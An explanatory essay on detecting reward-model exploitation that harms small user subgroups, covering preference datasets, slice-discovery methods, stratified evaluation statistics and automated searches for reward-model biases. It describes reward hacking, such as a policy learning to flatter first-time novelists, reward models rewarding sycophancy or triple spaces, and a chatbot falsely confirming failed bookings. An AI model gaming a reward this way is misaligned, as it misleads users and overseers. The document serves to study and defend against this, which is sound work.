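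Most preference datasets have nothing like this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare PRISM with HH-RLHF and with their own dataset, Community Alignment, which has annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
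| Answers linked to a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least 10 people | None | None | 2,582 |

HH-RLHF doesn't record who made each comparison, so nobody can recover a subgroup of labellers from it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences.

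Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 Americans at random, took the chatbot that those 100 rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. When all 100 were white, the chosen chatbot tended to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative 100. But it suited non-white participants worse, which the researchers could detect only because they had a record of participants' ethnicity.

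The chatbot rankings also changed with participants' region. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7b fell seven in Asia. Some of this may be noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

A recorded attribute can also be the wrong one to group by. Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in the same five countries choose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within each country, and differences between countries explained little of that variation, so comparing countries would have missed most of the disagreement.

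PRISM's survey has no question specifically about first novels. The closest question is about what people use language models for, and 31% of those who had used them answered creative writing. An evaluator could start with that group, but it presumably also includes published authors and people who want a short poem for a birthday card. If first-time novelists were a tenth of the group, harm confined to them would change the group's average by only a tenth as much as it changed their own.

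### Sorting prompts by language, task or topic

Subgroups can be defined from the prompts, which even an anonymous dataset contains, and the policy can also observe any subgroup defined this way. Language is the simplest case, provided that the data include more than one language. About 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment are not in English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in HH-RLHF, so researchers cannot use either of the older datasets to measure how a reward model treats Hindi speakers.

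Some collections also label each prompt by task, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Finding topics usually takes more work. Kirk and colleagues turned each opening prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm then grouped nearby prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo named each group from typical examples. This produced 22 topics, including abortion, job search and recipes, but 30% of the prompts fitted none of them. These leftover prompts are worth keeping in a search for exploitation, because a reward model is likely to have the fewest comparisons to learn from on unusual prompts.

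Sorting by topic doesn't replace information about people. In one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Across such clusters, people still differed in which replies they preferred.

Language models can also generate the categories. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from LM Arena, each with a prompt, two replies and the user's choice. For every comparison, the model listed the topics and the likely reasons for the choice, such as conciseness or humour. It then merged similar entries, which reduced 3,012 topics to 74 and 4,469 reasons to 230. The researchers kept only the categories that occurred in at least 1% of the data, leaving 21 topics and 21 reasons.

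These categories are useful for comparing topics. Users who asked about computer science cared about accuracy and clarity and rarely about humour, which mattered more in the arts and humanities. But the 1% cut-off is a poor choice for finding small subgroups, because it removes every category with fewer than about 183 comparisons. It removed 53 of the 74 topics.

The evidence that these are the users' real reasons is also indirect. Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people choices that other users had made and asked them to tick any plausible reasons from a list. They ticked GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time, and "other reasons" only about 8% of the time. This shows that people find GPT-4o's reasons plausible, but the original users may have had different ones.

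One of the categories, writing and literature, should contain the first novels. Checking the reward model on this category would isolate the problem much better than checking it on all requests from creative writers, because the category leaves out those writers' questions about travel or taxes. The category would still mix first novels with sonnets, school essays and requests to invent a character's name.

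### Searching for slices with many errors

An algorithm can search for a subgroup that nobody has thought of if it has some measure of error to guide it. The idea comes from medical imaging. Researchers found that a classifier for collapsed lungs worked well on X-rays that showed a chest drain and much less well on those that didn't. A drain means a doctor has already treated the patient, so the classifier was worst for the people who most needed a diagnosis. The label "collapsed lung" covered both groups, a problem the researchers called hidden stratification.

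With preference pairs, the obvious error is a pair in which the reward model gives the higher score to the reply that the person rejected. Two algorithms, Slice Finder and SliceLine, search for combinations of recorded attributes where errors are common. They start with single conditions, such as "the topic is writing", and then add others, such as "the prompt is over 500 words". SliceLine ranks a slice by

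score = α × (error rate in slice / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (1 / share of slice − 1)

The first part of the score rises with the slice's error rate, and the second penalizes small slices. The weight α sets the balance between them. The whole dataset scores 0, and the algorithm reports only slices that score above 0.

The hypothetical subgroup from earlier has 2% of the prompts, and the reward model was wrong on 70% of its pairs, against 25.9% overall. SliceLine would give this subgroup a score of −0.83 with α = 0.95 and not report it, but with α = 0.99 the score would be +1.20. The team would therefore have to choose α with small subgroups in mind before running the search.

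The number of combinations is a bigger problem. If each of PRISM's ten demographic attributes had five possible values, there would be 50 single conditions, 1,125 pairs of conditions and 15,000 triples. A typical triple would match 12 of the 1,500 participants, and many triples would look bad by chance. SliceLine can skip narrower versions of any slice that is already too small, which saves computing time but adds no data to the slices that remain.

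These searches also work only with attributes that somebody recorded. "This is the user's first novel" would not be among them unless a person or a language model had added it to the data. Domino, an algorithm designed for images, avoids this requirement by using embeddings:

1. It converts every image into an embedding, using a model that places images and their written descriptions in the same space.
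2. It clusters the images by embedding, correct label and the classifier's prediction together, so that each cluster contains similar images with similar mistakes.
3. It describes each cluster by finding the phrases whose embeddings are closest to it.

For preference data, the embedding would have to cover the prompt and both replies, and the reward model's preferred reply would replace the classifier's prediction. A successful search might find a cluster of first-novel manuscripts for which the reward model wrongly favours the more flattering reply, even though nobody had created a category for first novels.

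### Which errors should guide the search?

Which error the search looks for probably matters as much as which algorithm it uses. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a reward model that perfectly predicted the gullible users' ratings would leave no prediction errors for a search to find. Such a search could find neglected groups, since a shared reward model often gets their choices wrong, but it would also return many prompts on which people simply disagree.

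Finding exploitation requires cases where the reward model disagrees with a reference standard. For the novels, an error would be a pair in which the reward model prefers the flattering reply and an experienced editor prefers the honest one. Collecting editors' judgments makes the search more expensive. If editors judged 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, only about 40 would come from a subgroup that makes up 2% of the data.

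### Do people understand the slices?

An algorithm such as Domino outputs groups of examples, called slices, and a person has to work out what the examples in each slice have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They ran Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on the errors of a model that recognises objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of 20 photographs and wrote down what kind of image they thought the model did badly on. Some slices were random samples of errors, included as a baseline.

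The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
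| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The improvement is useful, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were still wrong.

People also had no easy way of telling which descriptions were wrong. Even descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a slice were correct only 60% of the time, against 61% for all the slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms cause this, because they are built to return errors. For example, a slice may consist of the few snowy stop signs that a model missed, even though the model recognises stop signs in snow well in general.

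The students also often disagreed about the same slice. Three students described each slice, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, all three descriptions were different.

Letting people guide the search may help. In a user study, people using *VLSlice* (2023), an interactive tool for exploring image collections, found larger and more coherent slices than they did with a baseline tool. They collected about 85 more images but did not find significantly more slices. The study measured whether the images belonged together, but Johnson and colleagues found that this does not indicate whether a description is correct.

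Both studies used photographs, which people can take in at a glance. Twenty preference pairs could easily contain 10,000 words, so I expect people to agree even less about what the pairs have in common. A team that finds a cluster of overpraised manuscripts should treat the label "first novels" as a guess and test it on new manuscripts, including ones where the reward model might do well.

### Describing the preferences themselves

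It is also possible to start from how the replies differ, instead of from people, prompts or errors. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this automatically. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts each of the two replies into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the method subtracts one list from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any given pair. The restriction pushes each feature towards one recognisable difference, and the feature's sign shows which reply has more of it.
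3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature affects which reply people choose.

For a feature with value z, the regression is

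P(reply A preferred) = sigmoid(a + bz + cℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in length between the replies, and training fits a, b and c. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer replies. Without it, a feature such as "gives specific details" could appear popular just because detailed replies tend to be long.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features they found. The third column gives the change in how often a reply wins when it has the feature, with length held constant.

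| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
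| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

The first two rows conflict. LM Arena's users vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer a reply that declines a harmful request. Users of LM Arena and Reddit also tend to favour jokes and an informal tone, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM tend to disfavour them. Developers commonly merge such datasets for training, so the labelling standard becomes hidden context. Comparing the datasets' features before merging them would reveal the conflict.

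Movva and colleagues also tested whether they could use a feature to repair the data. On LM Arena, they took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the safe reply in 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, where guessing would get 25%. A model trained after the swap chose it in 46.2%, and performance in other areas hardly changed. So a fairly small part of the data caused much of the unsafe behaviour, and the method found it without anyone specifying refusals in advance.

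The descriptions still need checking by hand. Annotators tended to reject replies that mentioned sustainability, and when the researchers read the pairs, they found that these replies had brought it up where it wasn't relevant. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, even when users ask about it.

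### From preferences to groups of people

If the data link answers to annotators, the same regression can show who differs from the majority. Movva and colleagues let the weight b vary by annotator in Community Alignment. Most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and this group would have been hard to define in advance.

They also tested whether the weights varied with recorded attributes. The clearest difference was between people of different political leanings, who disagreed about replies that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. A search that starts from preferences can therefore suggest which demographic comparisons are worth making.

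For the novels, the method might find a feature like "praises the work instead of criticising it". That alone wouldn't identify a subgroup, but the team could estimate the feature's effect separately for each topic. If praise raised the win rate by 12 points in general and by 30 points for manuscripts, that would be a good reason to examine the manuscripts. It would not prove exploitation, since manuscripts that people send to a chatbot could be better than the rest of their writing. An editor would still have to read some of them to check.

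### What embeddings leave out

Across five of the datasets, the 32 features achieved an average of 67% of a trained reward model's gain over guessing when predicting people's choices, measured by AUC. The share was 93% for LM Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so using these features to search for unusual preferences in HH-RLHF would miss most of what its reward model had learned.

Part of the gap probably comes from leaving out the prompt. Movva and colleagues used embeddings of the replies alone, because adding the prompt made little difference on average. They suspect that a reply often implies what the user asked. A reply that congratulates the user on "your debut" would indicate that the prompt was about a first novel, but one that says "this is wonderful" would not. In HH-RLHF, embeddings that also represented how the reply related to the prompt predicted choices noticeably better.

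The number of features matters too. With 32 features, the method found 24 distinct ones in Community Alignment, and with 128 it found 72. The larger set was more repetitive, so the researchers chose 32 as a compromise for describing a dataset, but the larger set seems safer for finding rare subgroups.

The descriptions are also fairly rough. The average correlation between a feature and the language model's labels was only 0.33, though that includes features whose descriptions the researchers discarded. Three machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 descriptions and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful but, as with the photographs, that doesn't show the descriptions are correct.

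More features would not help with information that the embedding doesn't contain. Embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, which is why Movva and colleagues removed maths and coding questions. The chatbot that lied about failed bookings is an even harder case, because a false confirmation can match a true one word for word, and no clustering of the text could then separate them. The team would need the booking tool's error log, which is a recorded attribute of the conversation.

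### When the replies are too similar

All these methods can find a preference only if the replies in the dataset gave people a chance to express it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, nobody can choose a religious one, and the data will show no disagreement.

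This seems to be common. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and found that their English replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. A typical dataset offers people up to four replies per prompt, but sets of four from the same model included at least one reply with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over the models. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably help.

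They then tried to train models on PRISM's prompts to favour particular values, with GPT-4o choosing the preferred reply in each pair. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, did little better than chance at moving towards the chosen values. The researchers next asked a single model for four new replies at once that represented diverse values. Replies from models trained on these beat the original model's in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Asking for replies this way also increased the share of sets of replies that included a traditional one from 15% to 60%.

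However, asking for diverse values is unlikely to help the novelists, because the missing reply might be an honest one. If all four replies praise the manuscript, an editor can only choose the least flattering. The team would have to explicitly request candid assessments, of manuscripts and of other kinds of work, before comparisons could show whether the reward model undervalues them.

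## How is a subgroup-by-subgroup evaluation carried out?

Once a team has a list of subgroups, it can use stratified evaluation to test whether training has harmed any of them. The team samples each subgroup separately, measures how training changed the answers there, and only then combines the results. Most of the difficulty is statistical. Small subgroups contain few conversations, and a team that tests many subgroups will find some that look harmed by chance.

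### From a list of subgroups to a result

Suppose a team has retrained a writing assistant and suspects that it now overpraises first novels, which make up 2% of requests. Before seeing any results, the team sets the rule that defines each subgroup and chooses the reference standard, in this case the judgement of experienced editors. It then draws 1,000 prompts from each of four subgroups, because a random sample of 4,000 would contain only about 80 first novels.

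The old and new policies both answer every prompt. Editors read the two answers in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which, and choose the better one. The reward model also scores both answers, which takes very little compute. The team subtracts the old answer's score from the new one's, since only score differences on the same prompt are meaningful.

Using the same prompts also saves labels. If the editors graded each answer separately, the variance of the average difference over n prompts would be

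2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

where σ² is the variance of the grades and ρ is the correlation between the two policies' grades on the same prompt. With ρ = 0.6, the team needs 60% fewer prompts for each policy than if the two policies had answered different ones.

Here are some invented results. A win rate of 50% means that the editors saw no change overall.

| Subgroup | Share of requests | Change in proxy reward | New policy's win rate | 95% interval |
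|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business writing | 70% | +0.8 | 56% | 53% to 59% |
| Essays | 20% | +0.9 | 54% | 51% to 57% |
| Later novels | 8% | +1.1 | 52% | 49% to 55% |
| First novels | 2% | +2.4 | 44% | 41% to 47% |
| Everyone, reweighted | 100% | +0.9 | 55% | 53% to 57% |

First novels have the two signs of subgroup exploitation, since the proxy reward rose and the editors preferred the old answers. The bottom row comes from the stratified estimator, which weights each subgroup by its share of real requests, w(g), and not by its share of the sample:

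estimate = Σ w(g) × ȳ(g)

variance = Σ w(g)² × s²(g)/n(g)

Here ȳ(g) is the average outcome in subgroup g, s²(g) is the variance of the outcomes, and n(g) is the number of comparisons. A plain average of the 4,000 comparisons would give 51.5%, because first novels are a quarter of the sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact variance for sampling from a fixed pool of prompts, which multiplies each term by the fraction of the subgroup left unsampled.

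Oversampling makes the overall figure less precise. A random sample of 4,000 would have estimated the mean to within about 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.3, but the estimate for first novels would have been uncertain by 11 points instead of 3. Neyman allocation, which minimises the variance of the mean, makes n(g) proportional to w(g) × s(g), so it would give first novels only about 80 of the 4,000 comparisons. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee every subgroup a minimum number of comparisons and divide the rest in proportion to each subgroup's share.

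Subgroups often overlap, and then their shares add up to more than 100%. Membership in ten subgroups can combine in 1,024 ways, too many to sample separately. The team can instead record each prompt's probability of entering the sample and weight its result by the inverse of that probability, which gives correct averages for the whole population and for every subgroup.

The published result should report the worst subgroup's score and the mean score, each with an uncertainty interval, along with the number of subgroups tested. Many evaluations omit the intervals. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

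### How many comparisons are enough?

To choose the sample size, the team has to decide what decline it wants to be able to detect. If the true win rate is p, the number of comparisons needed to distinguish it from 50% is roughly

n = [0.5 × z₁ + √(p(1 − p)) × z₂]² / (0.5 − p)²

z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning the test detects a real decline four times out of five.

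| True win rate | Comparisons for one subgroup | Random prompts needed if the subgroup is 2% of requests | Comparisons per subgroup when testing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 190 | 9,500 | 460 |
| 45% | 780 | 39,000 | 1,860 |
| 47.5% | 3,140 | 157,000 | 7,470 |

The third column shows the benefit of oversampling. A team using random prompts would need 39,000 to detect a decline that it could detect with 780 well-chosen ones. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Testing 100 subgroups instead of one multiplies the number of comparisons needed in each by about 2.4.

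These numbers assume that every comparison is independent. If 78 people each supply ten comparisons, and two comparisons from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the resulting 780 comparisons provide only about as much information as 410 comparisons from different people. For subgroups of people, the team should therefore recruit more people before it collects more prompts from each.

Measuring a later outcome, such as the novelists' opinion of the feedback after a month, requires more people because each person can use only one of the two policies. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 people per policy, four times as many in total as the paired comparison.

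Rare but serious failures need a different calculation. If the team reads 300 conversations and finds no case of dangerous advice, the true rate could still be almost 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no case about 5% of the time. Finding no cases in n conversations shows only that the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the 300 conversations are a random sample, only about six of them come from a subgroup with 2% of the traffic, and the rate in that subgroup could be as high as 39%.

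### Keeping false alarms under control

If training changed nothing in any of 100 subgroups, about five would still show a statistically significant change at the 5% level, and half of those would look like declines. With 100 comparisons in each subgroup, the lowest win rate would be about 37% on average. So without a correction, the worst subgroup would almost always appear to have declined, even though nothing had changed.

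The Bonferroni correction prevents this, but at the cost of missing real declines. A team that wants a list of subgroups to investigate may prefer to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(k) ≤ k × q/m

where k is its position in the list and q is the acceptable share of false alarms. It then flags that subgroup and all those before it. Suppose that the six smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0021, 0.0038, 0.0047 and 0.012, and the rest are larger. With q = 10%, the procedure flags the first five, whereas Bonferroni at 5% flags only the first. The guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively correlated in a certain way, which is plausible for overlapping subgroups but not certain.

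Neither correction works if the team picks a subgroup after looking at the results and counts only that test. In the extreme case, the team could pick all the prompts on which the new policy lost, and its win rate there would be zero by construction. The best remedy is to confirm the finding on fresh data. If a search through one dataset suggests three subgroups, the team can collect new prompts for those three and correct for three tests. Detecting a 45% win rate then takes about 1,040 comparisons per subgroup.

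A milder form of the problem appears when a team uses a pilot to decide where to collect more labels and then pools the pilot labels with the new ones. Liu, Zou and colleagues simulated this on evaluations of 19 question-answering systems. When the final quotas were based on the pilot alone, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

Shrinkage is another common remedy. It pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the overall mean M, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy:

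adjusted estimate = M + [V/(V + SE²)] × (estimate − M)

SE is the standard error of the estimate, and V is the variance of the true win rates between subgroups. Suppose the mean win rate is 55%, the true win rates typically differ from it by 3 points, and one subgroup has a measured win rate of 37% with a standard error of 5 points. The adjusted estimate for that subgroup is 50%. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the adjusted estimate would be 41%.

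Shrinkage works well when subgroups all differ a little, but exploitation may badly affect only one subgroup. If 99 subgroups had a true win rate of 55% and one had 37%, V would be only 3.2, and shrinkage would move an accurate but noisy estimate of 37% to 53%. Shrunken estimates are useful for deciding which subgroups to retest first, but they can't show that a subgroup is safe.

### Searching all combinations

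A list of subgroups can also miss harm that occurs only where two of them overlap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it passes every test on a single attribute, but it rejects every black woman. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that common methods for making classifiers fair often pass tests on single attributes but fail on combinations.

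With 30 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a rule can require, forbid or ignore, there are about 206 trillion possible rules, each defining a subgroup. A Bonferroni correction for testing all of them raises the number of comparisons needed per subgroup to detect a 45% win rate from 780 to only about 8,200. Many subgroups have fewer comparisons than that. For the larger ones, the obstacle is computation, because 206 trillion subgroups are too many to check individually, and Kearns and colleagues prove that there is, in general, no reliable shortcut.

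The proof links the search to weak agnostic learning. In that task, some rule in a given class predicts a yes-or-no label clearly better than chance, and the learner must find a rule that also beats chance, even if by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means no rule has to be perfect. For the writing assistant, the label could be whether the editors preferred the old answer.

Suppose the new policy loses 50% of comparisons overall but 70% in a subgroup with 2% of the prompts. Someone who guessed "loss" for that subgroup and "win" for every other prompt would be right 50.8% of the time, so membership in the harmed subgroup predicts losses slightly better than chance. Conversely, any rule that predicts losses better than chance picks out a set of prompts where losses are unusually common. A fast method for finding harmed subgroups would therefore provide a fast method for finding such rules, and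 vice versa.

Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. So under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always find the harmed subgroup in a reasonable time. Kearns and colleagues stress that ordinary methods such as logistic regression still often learn such rules well on real data. They used linear regression to audit a classifier on a crime dataset, covering every subgroup that a weighted sum of 18 attributes can define.

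A positive result from such a search is much more informative than a negative one. The team can easily confirm the harm to a reported subgroup with new prompts, but an empty result could mean either that no subgroup is harmed or that the method missed one.

The measure that Kearns and colleagues use also gives more weight to large subgroups. They multiply a subgroup's share of the population by its gap from the overall rate, and ignore the gap if the product is below a chosen tolerance. The subgroup above has a product of 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, the same as a gap of 0.8 percentage points affecting half the population. Some allowance for size is unavoidable, because nobody can measure a rate accurately in a tiny subgroup. But a team looking for severe harm to 2% of users has to set the tolerance very low.

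### What multicalibration guarantees

Another approach is to build a predictor that is accurate in every subgroup from the start. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, strengthen this to multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every sufficiently large subgroup in a chosen class:

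|average true probability among members of S with prediction v − v| ≤ α

for each subgroup S and each prediction v, with a small allowance for predictions that very few members receive. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be calibrated for the neighbourhood as a whole but unfair to the people there who reliably repay. Multicalibration rules this out if the class contains a rule that identifies those people.

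For a reward model that predicts which answer people will choose, this would prevent the low accuracy in small subgroups described earlier, provided the class includes those subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that one can adjust an existing predictor to be multicalibrated without making it less accurate overall. However, they also prove that learning such a predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, so a rich class brings back the computational problem.

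Multicalibration can reduce neglect and chance errors in small subgroups, but it offers little protection against ratings that reward harm. Like a personalised reward model, a multicalibrated one predicts such ratings accurately, so a policy trained on its scores can still learn to flatter first-time novelists. Multicalibration's guarantee also applies only to answers like those in the data, not to the new ones the policy learns to produce.

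### When a model does the judging

Editors are expensive, so the team may want a language model to judge most of the comparisons. If the judge overrates all answers about novels equally, the error raises both policies' scores and mostly cancels out. The comparison becomes biased when the judge overrates something that training has added, such as praise or length.

Suppose that editors would choose the new answers to first novelists 44% of the time, but the judge chooses them 58% of the time. On all other requests, the judge agrees with the editors on average. Its overall win rate is off by 0.3 percentage points, so it would almost certainly pass a check on a random sample, even though it favors the new answers to first novelists and editors would favor the alternatives.

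The solution is to have editors judge some comparisons in each subgroup and use them to correct the judge there. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, show how to do this and still get valid confidence intervals. For a win rate, the estimate in subgroup g is approximately

humans' average on the labelled comparisons + λ(g) × [judge's average on all comparisons − judge's average on the labelled ones]

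The weight λ(g) is the covariance between human and judge verdicts in the subgroup, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the humans', λ(g) is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

For first novels, the judge might assess 5,000 comparisons and prefer the new answers in 58%. Editors assess 200 of these and prefer the new answers in 43%, while the judge prefers them in 57% of the same 200. If the editors and the judge agree on 76% of the 200, λ is about 0.55, and the corrected win rate is 43% + 0.55 × (58% − 57%) = 43.6%, which is free of the judge's bias. The margin of error is 5.8 points, compared with 6.9 from the editors' labels alone. Without the judge, reaching 5.8 points would take about 280 editors' labels.

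That is a fairly modest saving, and a subgroup still needs hundreds of human labels before the team can detect a small decline. Fisch and colleagues report a larger saving on Seahorse, a dataset of summaries in several languages, where 300 human ratings with the judge gave as narrow an interval as about 600 without it. But they were estimating an overall average, and their strata were ten ranges of the judge's scores, not groups of users. Their guarantee also holds only for large samples, so an interval based on 20 labels from a rare subgroup may be too narrow.

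Much of the benefit may come from using the judge's scores to choose the sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues divided comparisons into ten ranges by judge score, had humans label a proportional sample from each range, and took a weighted average of the labels. In their main tests on three preference datasets and the 19 question-answering systems, adding the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. When they fitted a separate correction in each range from the available preference labels, the error grew by 3% to 9% because each fit used so few labels. A team with little data can therefore start with the simpler method, without a correction, inside each subgroup.

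The evaluation shouldn't allocate human labels according to the judge's confidence, though. In the same experiments, allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty reduced the error by up to 49.5% for one question-answering system but increased it by 71.7% for another. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that a set of answers was good, so the set received five human labels instead of 25, but people approved of only 77% of those answers. A subgroup where the judge is confidently wrong would likewise get the fewest checks.

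### Training on the worst subgroup

Some methods use the worst-group figure as a training objective. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the largest group loss by giving more weight to groups on which the policy has done badly so far. On opinion data from five countries, this lowered the worst group's loss and narrowed the gap between groups, though they warn that average performance may suffer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, guarantee a bound for every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They also prove that the bound cannot improve in the worst case if what the policy can observe about users carries no information about their preferences. Such methods depend on how the groups are drawn. If the gullible users in the therapy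 simulation, who make up 2% of users, were spread evenly over five countries, they would be 2% of each country's data, and balancing the countries would not help them. Making gullible users a separate group could even make things worse, because giving them more weight trains the policy to produce the harmful replies they choose.

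## How are reward-model errors found that occur only in some contexts?

Comparing an old policy with a new one reveals harm only after the team has trained the new one. Before then, the team can test the reward model by checking whether it gives high scores to bad replies. Some of its likely faults are well known. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three.

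A fault that occurs on only one kind of prompt is harder to find, because a test has to check for that particular fault on that kind of prompt. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, is based on the observation that these models can rely on several attributes of a reply, and that the ones that matter vary between datasets. Testing for a list of known biases on general prompts will therefore miss some faults.

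### Letting a language model look for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have language models both suggest the faults and test them. They audited Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search has six steps:

1. The researchers write down 20 topics, such as medical advice or debugging Python code. A language model turns each topic into many user prompts.
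2. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. Another language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and lists features that set the high-scoring ones apart. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for reward-model biases, because it might then just list the ones it knows from its training.
4. A rewriting model adds each feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
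5. The reward model scores the versions with and without the feature, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better of the two.
6. The search keeps the most promising features, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats the test.

For a feature A, the test gives two numbers:

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

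A feature counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. These conditions roughly match the two signs of exploitation, with the judge as the reference standard, but they compare two versions of an answer instead of a policy before and after training.

In each round, the search discards features with a low R or a high J and keeps those with the best combinations of the two. Its strangest result shows why several rounds help. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, so the search began with "contains minor spelling errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40 points. A variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76, but the next, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91. This led to triple spaces between all words, which in that round raised the reward by 0.41 points, while the judge preferred them only 3% of the time.

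Several rounds of variation seemed to work better than testing one large batch with the same budget of 320 features. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so this comparison is tentative.

### What the search found

The researchers then tested the surviving features on new prompts, using three different rewriting models and correcting for multiple testing. After they removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. They tested these again on prompts that the search had never used, and the results held for 10 of them with both the reward model and the judge. The last column of this table shows how often each feature occurred in the sampled answers before rewriting.

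| Topic of the prompts | Feature that raised the reward | Answers that already had it |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official, with no source | 1.6% |
| The model's consciousness | Technical terms explained in brackets | 5.5% |
| The model's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously from conversations | 10.2% |
| Political opinions | An opening that promises objective analysis | 0.4% |
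| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 0.0% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Praise for the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism | 33.1% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Encouragement to gather evidence | 16.5% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Advice to see a professional if the topic causes distress | 6.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | 5.5% |
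| Unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.0% |

Seven candidates passed the earlier test but did not meet the stricter final threshold. Some of them may still be real biases that were too weak to meet it.

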